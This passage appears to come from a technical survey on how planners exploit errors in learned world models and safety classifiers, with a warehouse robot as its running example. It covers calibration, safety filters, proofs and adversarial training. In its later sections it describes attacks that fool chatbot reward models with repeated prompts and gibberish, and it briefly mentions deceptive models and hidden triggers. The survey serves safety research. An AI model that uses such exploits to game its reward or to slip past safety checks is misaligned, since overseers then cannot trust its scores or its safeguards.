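3. The small network estimates, from each pair of consecutive predicted states, the sum of the actions that would connect them.
4. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the candidate and averages the squared differences. This average is the mismatch r(a).
5. It adds the mismatch to the predicted cost and keeps the candidates with the lowest total.

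The total cost of a candidate a is

$$\tilde{c}(a) = \hat{c}(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat{c})}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a)$$

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ is the spread of a quantity among the current round's candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β, which the researchers chose on about 50 separate problems, sets how much the mismatch counts.

The network estimates the sum of five actions because many different five-action sequences lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom it predicted the sums almost perfectly, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

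On Wall, the check raised the success of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% and reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%. It needed no change to the world model and added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers measured this. Stopping at the best round would have given 56% success, and penalizing plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed gave 61%.

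The check only has to make a bad plan's mismatch large enough to cancel the false advantage in its predicted cost; it doesn't have to detect every bad plan. But the small network is also a learned model, and the planner now searches against it too. When the search on Wall continued to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, which suggests that a longer search can partly overcome this protection.

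The check also catches only some wrong predictions, because it compares the robot's actions only with the robot's own predicted movement. If the world model wrongly predicts that a worker will step aside, the robot's actions can still match its predicted movement perfectly. The check can't catch a mislabeled future or an unspecified harm either, because the prediction may be correct in those cases.

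### Thirteen combinations

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides CEM, they used model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidate plans with weights that depend on their predicted costs. In the table, "lost" is the share of the problems solved after at least one round that the final plan failed to solve. For MPPI, the losses are for the averaged plan, while the success rates are for a sampled plan.

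| World model | Task | Planner | Lost | Final success | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
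| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Seven combinations, covering both planners and all three world models, lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always ruin a good plan. In five of those six, success was lower with the check than without it, and none of the six gained significantly. A developer should therefore test whether long searches ruin good plans before adding the check.

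Four of the seven bad results come from Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced the failures there to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moves twice as far per unit of action as the stored positions indicate. The model learned both rates, so it often underestimated how far an action would carry the agent, and the search exploited this with actions that were too large. Retraining DINO-WM with corrected positions raised CEM's success to 82% and reduced its losses to 5%.

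The most dramatic result thus partly reflects bad data and shouldn't be read as a typical rate. It is still worrying, because the model had passed its ordinary validation test with the mistake in place, and the planner found it within about a dozen rounds. A warehouse dataset will probably contain unnoticed mistakes of its own. The losses on Cube and Reacher also still have no such explanation.

An agent that replans can recover from many of these failures. Under the standard procedure on Wall, which stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, CEM succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%. But replanning cannot undo an injury, and it prevents one only if the robot detects the danger before carrying out the harmful part of the plan.

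### From a goal score to a safety cost

All of these planners exploited a goal score. CEM minimized the predicted distance to the goal, so it favored plans that model errors made seem closer to the goal. None of the tasks had a safety label. Inferring that a planner would also find harmful plans that a classifier passes requires assuming that such plans tend to score well on the goal, since a veto does not rank the plans it passes.

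Some experiments come closer to this situation because the agent must keep a learned safety cost below a limit. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) uses almost the same design as the warehouse robot, combining a planner similar to CEM with a classifier that predicts whether a state violates a constraint. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) started from constrained CEM and tested what happens when the planner makes no allowance for errors.

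In one of their tasks, a simulated robot earns reward for running forward, but its average speed must stay below a limit of 152. A neural network predicts the cost, which here is the robot's speed. The goal therefore conflicts directly with the constraint, and plans score well when the learned models underestimate their speed.

| Planner | Cost (limit 152) | Episodes over the limit, out of 100 | Reward |
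|---|---|---|---|
| CEM without a constraint | 344 | 79 | 2,331 |
| Constrained CEM | 198 | 80 | 1,588 |
| Constrained CEM with an adaptive penalty | 144 | 2 | 1,456 |

The learned constraint slowed the robot considerably, but it still broke the limit about as often as with no constraint. Adding the penalty nearly eliminated the violations and reduced the reward by only 8%. In a second task, where a car must never skid, violations fell from 184 of 200 episodes to 93.

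The penalty raises the predicted cost of an action wherever the world model is uncertain. After each episode, a simple rule adjusts its weight κ:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa + \alpha\,(\text{true cost} - \text{limit})$$

If the robot ran too fast, κ grows and the next plans become more cautious. This works well for speed, which a developer can measure without hurting anyone. A warehouse can't wait for injuries before adjusting κ, though it could perhaps use near misses instead.

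Ma and colleagues also proved that if the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the effect of the world model's error, any plan that meets the stricter limit meets the real one. The proof assumes the true cost of each state is known, so it covers errors in the world model's predictions but not errors in a classifier's labels.

This is the closest evidence for the inference from goal scores to safety, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure how much of the excess speed came from wrong predictions and how much from the cost network. They also didn't separate the effect of the search favoring plans with errors from that of errors any plan would have had. The penalty also acts like a stricter speed limit, which might have prevented many violations by itself.

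*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of selection better, though its agents learn a policy directly, without a planner or a world model. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost is subject to the optimizer's curse, so the chosen action tends to cost more than its estimate. The learned estimates were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 episodes, under two training methods and in several environments. Some actions that broke the constraint therefore looked safe, and the agent chose them for their high reward.

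The same bias should affect constrained CEM when too few candidates satisfy the cost constraint, because the method then keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* reports a related effect when several networks estimate the cost. Training on the lowest of their estimates led to dangerous violations, training on the highest made the agent perform worse, and training on the average was the best compromise.

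### Planners that stayed within their limits

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023). Its agents were trained to reach targets in simulated spaces full of obstacles, using camera images, and some of them planned with constrained CEM over a learned cost. The agents had almost no collisions by the end of training, and in two of the tasks an agent earned as much reward as one trained without any safety constraint. A planner therefore does not inevitably exploit a learned safety cost, at least when the agent keeps learning from the real costs of its own behavior.

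*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* later tested SafeDreamer on seven tasks, using position and distance readings instead of images, and found less favorable results. SafeDreamer had few safety violations but also earned little reward. On a course with many obstacles, it had no violations and earned about a fifth of the reward of an unconstrained agent. On two tasks with more complicated robot bodies, it failed to learn at all. Some of its safety may come from doing very little.

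"Almost no collisions" is also a much weaker standard than high-stakes reliability. Huang and colleagues evaluated each agent on 10 episodes and repeated each experiment five times. Even 50 episodes without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of 6%.

Huang and colleagues found that the quality of the world model strongly affected how far an agent could reduce its costs, and they attribute an older method's failure to keep improving to an inaccurate model. A newer paper, *When World Models Lie* (2026), focuses on such errors. It uses a simulated car and a robot arm to test safety filters trained on a world model's predictions, and proposes adapting the filters in response to the errors.

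Wang and colleagues found few experiments that measure both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans that a search then selects. Nobody seems to have published the direct test for a safety classifier, which would resemble the one on Wall. Researchers would freeze the world model and the classifier, let CEM search for a fast delivery, and carry out its plan in a simulator after every round. They would measure what share of the plans that passed the classifier hurt someone, and whether that share grew as the search went on.

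## Calibrated and proved limits on a classifier's misses

Some researchers try to put an upper limit on a classifier's misses, so that under stated conditions at most, say, 2% of harmful actions get through. They either calibrate the classifier, using known examples of harm to set its threshold, or prove the limit mathematically. Much of this work concerns robots and builds on latent safety filters.

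### Filters with a backup policy

A latent safety filter uses the world model's latent state to check each action before the robot carries it out. If the action fails, a backup policy takes over, for instance by braking. Many later papers use the version from *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025).

Such a filter has to act before the harm is visible. In one of their simulations, a robot arm lifts a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the blocks lay flat by step 28, but the arm had hit them so hard by step 14 that no later action could have saved them. The filter therefore computes a safety value V, where higher means safer:

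$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}$$

Here ℓ is a failure classifier that gives a negative number when the latent state z shows a failure, and z'ₐ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is negative if a failure has already happened or every available action leads to one. The backup policy takes the action with the highest V.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm that picks up an open bag of candy. A poorly trained policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. The filter failed on some bags of a different candy, which were stiffer than the bags in its training data. The method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

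The formula for V also contains a search, so the optimizer's curse applies here too, and V can be high because of an escape route that doesn't exist. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering one of the forbidden areas, and when the world model predicted a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place instead.

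To fix this, they train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure. In a simulated task with 1,000 starting positions, a robot arm had to pull a block out of a stack. It failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter also intervened far more often, in about 38% of steps compared with 7% for the ordinary one. The drop in failures is a clear improvement, but the 20% was measured on one task and is not a bound.

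### Setting the threshold from harmful cases

Conformal calibration can turn almost any classifier into one with a bounded miss rate. The developers choose the highest miss rate they will accept, δ, and then:

1. collect n harmful cases that they did not use for training;
2. score these cases with the finished classifier;
3. multiply δ by n + 1 and round down to get a whole number k;
4. set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, and refuse every case that scores at least that high.

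To see why this works, add one new harmful case to the n old ones and rank all n + 1 by score. If they all came from the same source, the new case is equally likely to land in any position. It passes only if it is among the k lowest, so

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta$$

With 99 harmful cases and a δ of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and a new harmful case passes with probability at most 5%. This bound holds for any classifier, even one that gives random scores, but a random classifier would also refuse about 95% of the safe cases.

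Setting a very low limit on the miss rate requires a lot of data, because k has to be at least 1. For a δ of one in a million, the developers need 999,999 harmful cases. If 1% of recorded plans are harmful, as in the warehouse example, overseers would have to label about 100 million plans to find that many. The 2,447 injurious snippets in Redwood's test set could support a bound of one in 2,448 at best.

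At that limit, the threshold is the lowest score of any harmful case in the set. One harmless plan that an overseer mistakenly labels harmful could push the threshold so low that the robot refuses nearly everything. This is a realistic problem, since Redwood's labelers disagreed about hundreds of snippets.

The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. With n = 99 and k = 5, nine out of ten filters calibrated this way will have a true miss rate between about 2% and 9%. The bound applies to each harmful proposal separately. If a planner proposes 20 harmful actions in a day, a filter with a 5% miss rate will let through one on average. Refusing the others prevents harm only if the backup policy is safe.

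Some conformal guarantees bound something other than misses. Seo and colleagues calibrate their disagreement threshold on familiar situations, which limits how often the filter raises a false alarm by treating a familiar situation as unfamiliar. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, and calibrates a measure of similarity to that picture. It then applies the same threshold to the safety value V, which hasn't been calibrated, and assumes that the errors in V are small. The guarantee therefore covers the similarity measure but not the robot's decisions.

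### Where the new cases come from

The ranking argument assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. This holds if the developers fix the classifier first and then draw all the cases independently from one source.

A planner easily breaks this assumption. Suppose the warehouse developers calibrate on harmful plans generated from random movements. Many of these plans go straight at a worker, and the classifier gives them high scores. The planner's harmful plans may instead be fast routes that pass slightly too close to someone. The classifier could then miss 80% of the planner's harmful plans even if a 5% bound on its miss rate holds for the random ones.

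When the source changes, developers can try to repair the bound by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. Each case's weight is its new probability divided by its old one, the same ratio that measures optimization pressure. But developers have to estimate these ratios, and Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this can fail without warning.

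Leong tested four classifiers of harmful text. For three of them, the model that estimated the ratios could tell old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration case the same minimum weight and the correction did nothing. Compressing each text's representation to 32 numbers helped two of the classifiers considerably on the one kind of change where Leong measured it. A planner poses a harder problem because it may find kinds of plans that don't occur in the calibration set, and reweighting can't supply missing cases.

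### Checking a finished plan or steering the search

Developers can avoid the mismatch by calibrating on harmful plans from the planner itself. This works if the planner finishes its search before the filter checks the result.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests the method on a real robot arm, with a learned policy in place of a planner. The policy tilted an opaque bottle of rice without access to the filter's verdicts. The researchers let it spill 50 times, calibrated the filter on those spills with a target miss rate of 12%, and then ran the policy another 50 times with the filter on and a full bottle. The arm spilled rice in 14% of these runs, and the difference from the target is well within chance variation for 50 trials.

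Each run ended at the first refusal, so the arm behaved throughout just as it had during calibration. If the runs had continued, the backup policy would have brought the arm into situations it never reached without the filter, and the calibration might no longer have applied.

The same method should work for a cross-entropy method (CEM) planner that proposes blindly, like the one Mootz and colleagues used in their maze. The developers would freeze the planner, the world model and the classifier, then run many searches in a simulator. They would take one harmful proposal from each run, because proposals within a run resemble each other. The bound would then include the effect of the search, as long as the planner's settings and the mix of situations stayed the same.

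The warehouse robot's planner discards plans during its search if the classifier refuses them, so every plan it finishes has already passed the classifier. Every harmful plan it finishes is therefore a miss, and the miss rate among these plans is 100% at any threshold that lets the robot move. The developers could lower the threshold until the classifier catches the harmful plans they have collected, but the planner would then search for others that pass, and the calibration set would be out of date.

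The developers can still get a bound by having a second classifier check only the finished plan, as suggested earlier. The planner and the first classifier together act as a single proposer that is blind to the second classifier, so the developers can calibrate the second classifier on the harmful plans that the two produce. If one finished plan in 1,000 is harmful, collecting 99 harmful plans takes about 99,000 searches.

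The bound also requires the robot to stop after a refusal. If it kept searching when all its plans were harmful, and the classifier missed each one independently with 5% probability, the chance that at least one got through within 14 attempts would be just over half.

### When safe and harmful states look the same

Calibration limits misses even when the latent state leaves out important information, but the filter then blocks more safe actions. In the rice experiment, a camera could not show whether the bottle was full. The calibrated filter allowed 18% of harmless pours from an empty bottle with only the camera, and 60% with a touch sensor added. The spill rate with a full bottle was the same in both cases.

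Mootz and colleagues found a way to measure this limitation. If the encoder maps a safe state and a harmful state to the same latent state, any classifier that reads only the latent state and the action must give both the same label for any given action. A larger classifier or adversarial training would not help, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguishes the two states.

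Two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the researchers group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a harmful action.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and lets through no harmful action in the data. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ harmful actions. The filter has to refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe actions in it. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

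$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum. For example, if three cells contain 60, 30 and 10 safe actions and 0, 2 and 8 harmful ones, the overlap is 40%.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in the maze, with a randomly placed block visible only in the camera images. They calibrated each filter to pass at most 2% of harmful actions, and all three came close to that figure.

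| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Safety labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder was clearly the best. The planner reached 72% of its goals both with it and without any filter. The separate encoder reduced the share of episodes that ended against a wall from 37% to 6%, and the share that ended against the block from 11% to 1%.

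The misses on block collisions are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on an average bound. The filter in the top row passed about 2% of all harmful actions but 15% of those harmful only because of the block. Most harmful actions involved walls, and the filter could catch these using the ball's position and speed. To test whether it detected the block, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so the same action was safe in one and harmful in the other. This filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs.

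A warehouse filter could meet a 2% bound on its average miss rate and still miss most kneeling workers, if they are rare in the calibration set. A planner that saves time by driving past kneeling workers would then produce the harmful plans that the filter usually misses.

The overlap figures depend on the size of the cells. With twice as many groups of latent states, the overlap falls to about 85% for the planner's latent state and 37% for the separate encoder. The filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, partly because a trained classifier can tell actions apart within a cell, and partly because the filters had to meet only a 2% limit on misses, while the overlap assumes none. The experiment used one maze and one world model, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other robots. A separate encoder also recovers only information that the sensors provide,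 so it could not have told the full rice bottle from the empty one by camera.

### Certificates for small changes

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. Much of the work on proving robustness deals with small changes to a given input, as does the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. Suppose a classifier rejects plans that score above a threshold, and its score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If a plan scores m above the threshold, no change smaller than m/L can make the classifier pass it. For example, if the plan scores 0.30, the threshold is 0.10 and L is 2, the proof covers every change smaller than 0.1. Other methods can cover larger changes, but they give the same form of guarantee.

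A planner can choose plans that differ by more than small changes from those an overseer has labeled. If a plan has 25 movements, each described by two numbers between −1 and 1, and a certificate covers changes of up to 0.1 in each number, covering all possible plans takes 10⁵⁰ certificates.

A certificate can also hold for a wrong verdict. If the classifier wrongly passes a harmful plan, a certificate for that plan proves that the classifier passes all nearby plans too.

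### From the latent state to the real robot

Control engineers use a different kind of proof, which covers everything a robot does from a given starting region. It relies on a barrier function h, which is positive inside the region the robot should stay in. The controller must never let h fall faster than a fixed rate α times its current value. This limit shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

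If the engineers prove this inside a learned world model, the real robot may behave differently. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculate how much margin the difference requires. Let γ be the largest error in the world model's prediction of how fast the latent state changes, and let L be the most that h can change per unit of distance. For the real robot,

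$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h - L\gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \ge -\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}$$

When h reaches −Lγ/α, the right side of the first inequality is zero and h can't fall further. The proof therefore still holds if every latent state with h above −Lγ/α is safe. With L = 1, γ = 0.2 and α = 4, the required margin Lγ/α is 0.05.

γ is the largest error over all states in the region, not an average, so the margin holds even if a planner seeks out the worst errors. But γ is hard to measure. Lutkus and colleagues checked their conditions on a grid of points for a cart that balances a pole, a system whose state has four numbers. Ten grid points per number make 10,000 points. The latent state in one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations has 544 numbers, which makes such a grid impossible. Developers of camera-based robots would have to estimate γ from samples, and the result would no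 longer be a proof.

Even a perfect prediction of the latent state may not be enough to catch a failure. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, consider an encoder that keeps only the angle and speed of the pole and discards the position of the cart. Two runs begin with the pole in the same position but the cart in different places. Their latent states stay identical, yet the carts run off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9. No monitor that reads only the latent states and the actions could distinguish the two runs or warn of either failure in time.

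They therefore add a second margin to cover how much real safety can vary among states that share a latent state. If the hidden quantity tends to settle, this margin is finite. If it can grow without limit and make the robot ever less safe, no certificate based on the latent state exists.

One experiment used 60 small encoders, half of them trained to preserve the cart's position. For 29 of these 30, the two estimated margins left a region where a guarantee was possible. Of the other 30, one let the cart run off the track in testing, and the margins left no such region for the remaining 29. The world model's error would not have distinguished the two groups correctly, because it was on average slightly larger for the better encoders. Testing would hardly have distinguished them either, because 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track.

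### Verifying a plan against a learned definition of harm

All these proofs assume that someone can state mathematically which real situations are safe. This is easy for a cart on a track but much harder for an AI system that acts in the wider world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general design with three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model.

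In the warehouse, the planner could then search as hard as the developers liked, and the robot would carry out only plans that came with a proof. The proof could cover every path the world model allows a worker to take, including paths that no simulation sampled. But it would hold only within the world model, whose prediction errors a planner can exploit, and only for harm as the specification defines it.

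If the developers can't write down what counts as harm, they may use the learned classifier as the specification. The verifier would then prove that the injury score stays below the threshold in every future the model allows. It could validly prove this for a route over a kneeling worker whom the classifier labels as a box, and the robot would still hurt the worker. The planner would still choose the fastest plan with a valid proof, so its search would favor the classifier's misses much as it did before. The proof would rule out harm only if the classifier had no misses in any future the planner can reach, which adversarial training failed to achieve.

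Defenders of verification can reply that a specification need not cover everything people care about, and that much of it need not be learned. For the warehouse, it could require the robot to stay a meter away from people and to slow down when anyone is near. Engineers can write these rules in terms of distance and speed, and outsiders can inspect them. The rules can also err on the side of caution, for example by treating any unidentified object as a person. Any part of the specification that must be learned can be much slower and more thorough than a classifier that scores thousands of candidates, because the verifier needs to check only a few plans.

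This reply is convincing for robots, since most injuries they cause depend on distance, speed and force. It is much less convincing for chatbots, where harm depends on what a text means and how someone might use it, which nobody knows how to specify without a learned model.

Even in the warehouse, the robot needs a learned detector to find people. But the detector can examine the current camera image once, before the search begins, instead of judging thousands of predicted futures, so the planner can't search for an image that the detector gets wrong. If the detector misses a worker, the planner may well choose a route through that worker, but a longer search doesn't make the miss more likely. A calibrated limit on the detector's misses is therefore much easier to defend than one on the misses of a classifier inside the search.

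## Training the classifier on the planner's own finds, and judging those finds

If a planner keeps finding harmful plans that the safety classifier passes, developers can train the classifier on those plans. For the warehouse robot, they would repeat five steps:

1. They draw situations from the mix that the robot will meet at work.
2. In each situation, the planner searches against the current classifier with its full deployment budget, meaning as many candidates, rounds and steps ahead as the robot will use.
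3. The overseer gives a true verdict on every plan that the planner picks.
4. The developers add the misses to the training data with the correct label, along with the plans that proved safe.
5. They retrain the classifier and start again with new searches.

The planner needs its full budget because a shorter search may stop before it reaches the failures. On the Wall task, for example, the success of the cross-entropy method (CEM) began to fall only after round 11. The safe plans in step 4 keep the classifier from learning that anything a planner produces is dangerous.

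Some harmful plans don't belong in the classifier's training data. If the world model wrongly predicted that the robot would stop in time, the classifier correctly passed the predicted stop. Labeling that prediction "harmful" would teach the classifier to reject plans that really do stop the robot in time, so the developers should use the plan to correct the world model instead.

Saving the plans from earlier rounds of each search also helps. Tian and colleagues compared working plans with the failing plans that later replaced them, on 61 problems in Wall and 21 in Cube. In every case the world model had given the failing plan the lower predicted cost. Pairs like these show where a search went wrong, and collecting them takes only some extra runs in a simulator.

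### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop training when the planner no longer finds misses. But a few searches without a miss are weak evidence that none remain, and the chance of getting such a result by luck at least once grows with every round.

A better rule is to test each retrained classifier before accepting it. The developers freeze the classifier, run the planner against it in fresh situations, and accept it only if none of n finished plans is harmful. With n = 3/ε, a classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing if the planner's finished plans are harmful at a rate of ε or more. But if the developers test 20 such classifiers in a row, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%.

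To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5%, they can allow 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The exam in round r then needs

$$n_r = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{2^r}{0.05}$$

plans. For a harmful share of one in a million, that is 3.7 million plans in the first round and 9.9 million in the tenth. Most exams would be much shorter, because a bad classifier usually fails early. The developers can train on the plans that made it fail, but they need new situations for the next exam.

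### If each failure takes twice as long to find

Nobody knows how many rounds this would take. In 2018 Christiano illustrated the difficulty with a simple model in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The 24th failure would take about 194 days and the 25th about 388, so developers would reach the 24th in a year of search, or the 34th with a thousand times more computing power.

Christiano expected the real world to expose failures that training had missed, because it is far more complex than any training procedure. A planner's finds are easier to anticipate in one respect, since the developers can run exactly the same search. In this model, the robots find a new failure only if they search longer, in total, than the developers did. A thousand robots planning around the clock do 1,000 years of searching in one year. They would find ten new failures if the developers had tested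 for a year on one computer, and none if the developers had tested for a year on a thousand computers.

That is too optimistic if failures turn up at random. Suppose the Nth failure appears on average once in 2^N seconds, and the developers repair everything they find during a search of length T. The chance that they never saw the Nth failure is e^(−T/2^N), so the remaining failures together appear at a rate of

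$$\sum_N 2^{-N} e^{-T/2^N} \approx \frac{1.44}{T}$$

After 1,000 years' worth of testing, the thousand robots would still run into about 1.4 failures in their first year. Reducing that to one failure a century would take 144 times as much testing.

The doubling is an assumption that nobody has measured for a planner. The actual gain could be larger if one repair fixes a whole family of failures, or smaller if it fixes only the case in the training data. Redwood's results suggest a smaller gain, because training on thousands of attacks doubled the search time only once. In Go, too, new adversaries could still find plenty of failures after nine rounds of training.

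### Helping the attacker

In Christiano's model, making the attacker a thousand times faster lets it find only ten more failures. Slowing the growth in search time from each failure to the next helps far more. If the developers needed 1.5^N seconds to find the Nth failure while the planner still needed 2^N, the developers would reach the 42nd in a year, and the planner would take about 139,000 years to reach it. Christiano suggested several ways to make the attacker's job easier.

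One option is to use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a model's internal numbers represent. If the developers could see that the classifier recognizes people by their upright outline, they would immediately test it on kneeling workers. But Christiano warned that many rounds of training might remove the failures the tools can reveal and leave the ones they can't. He thought that unless developers trusted their methods a great deal, they should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and rethink the whole project instead of training the failure away.

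Another is to let the attacker change the model's internal state directly. In the warehouse, it could pick any latent state instead of searching for actions that lead there. The attacker needs limits, because otherwise it could win with states that no real scene would produce.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on this with Christiano, developed a version called relaxed adversarial training. The attacker doesn't have to produce a concrete input at all, only a description α of the inputs on which the model would fail. One example, which Hubinger credits to Christiano, is an AI that misbehaves only after seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored. No attacker could have written that input, but one that understood the model could have described it. The overseer then estimates

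$$P(\alpha)\times P(\text{failure}\mid\alpha)$$

and training penalizes the model for the largest such product the attacker can find. For instance, the attacker might describe "a worker kneeling beside a pallet in poor light". If the robot meets such a scene once in 1,000 tasks and then chooses a harmful plan 2% of the time, the product is one in 50,000. The true failure rate can't be lower than this, but it can be much higher, because the product leaves out every failure that doesn't fit the description. A small product is reassuring only if the attacker is good at finding descriptions.

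Readers objected that a model trained on this penalty might learn only to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the penalty only has to work until a model becomes deceptive, which would leave an ordinary overfitting problem. A safety classifier has no intentions to hide, so the warehouse faces only the overfitting problem, which is still serious because the overseer's estimates also contain errors.

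Both proposals depend on a strong overseer. Christiano hoped to build one by amplification, which means giving an AI system more time, tools or copies of itself until it is smarter than the model it judges.

### Feeding a planner's mistakes back to the world model

The closest test of the five-step loop trained a world model instead of a safety classifier. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based planner to search for a route to a goal, carried out its plan in a simulator, and trained the world model on the simulated outcome. They then ran the planner again on the retrained model.

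The loop didn't change the success rate on two of the three tasks, which stayed at 76% for pushing an object into place and 80% on Wall. In a maze, success rose from 68% to 88%, but even there the gap between the predicted and true distance to the goal didn't shrink.

Agrawal and colleagues got better results by training on recorded trajectories whose latent states and actions they had changed slightly, in whichever direction most increased the model's prediction error. This is a limited form of the attack on internal states, and it needs no simulator because each altered case keeps the recorded outcome as its label. This training raised success to 92%, 96% and 98% on the same three tasks.

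The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the predicted cost. The planner follows the slope of this cost toward better plans and can get trapped in misleading dips. Training on altered trajectories smoothed out many of these dips, while training on the planner's own mistakes left them in place. This explanation may not apply to CEM, which doesn't follow slopes. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a planner's own mistakes are always the best training data. None of the tasks involved harm, so nobody knows whether a safety classifier would respond the same way.

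### Reward models trained on attacks

Adversarial training has had more success with reward models for chatbots. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write bad answers that a reward model would score highly. Since they had no overseer who could judge every answer, they used a second reward model as a stand-in. The attacker's reward for an answer y to a prompt x was

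$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

as long as the target model R₁ scored the answer above average, and much lower otherwise. With λ above 1, the attacker looked for answers that the target liked and the second model strongly disliked.

The attack worked on leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to answers without punctuation, and a third to long texts with gibberish in the middle.

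To defend against the attack, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data of smaller reward models, each ranking an ordinary answer above an adversarial one. They trained a new model from scratch, attacked it again, and repeated the cycle. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They also used the new reward models for ordinary chatbot training, which also searches against the reward model, but in a different way. The chatbots kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model.

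This is a real gain, about the size of Redwood's, and accuracy on a standard benchmark didn't fall (84.0% compared with 83.3%). Further rounds helped little, and adding many more adversarial pairs made the final chatbots worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

When attacks stop succeeding, this shows only that this attacker can no longer find any with this search method. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a wider search can find. The researchers also trained a language model as the attacker, but they used a fixed random code to replace every token it wrote, so the reward model received gibberish. The attacker saw only the scores.

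At first, about 1% of the gibberish scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. After training, all 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's, even though the target ranked first on a leading benchmark. Completely random gibberish never succeeded, so the search had found something specific. In another version of the attack, the answers scored far below GPT-5's until they were nearly 2,000 tokens long, when the score jumped. A test on shorter answers would have missed this, just as a test with a shorter planning horizon could miss a robot's failures.

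Zhang, Huo and colleagues left adversarial training on such gibberish to future work, and they didn't attack the reward models that Bukharin and colleagues had hardened. Those models might resist it, but there is little reason to expect so, because the only attacks in their training were ones that a language model could write directly.

### Plans that look too good

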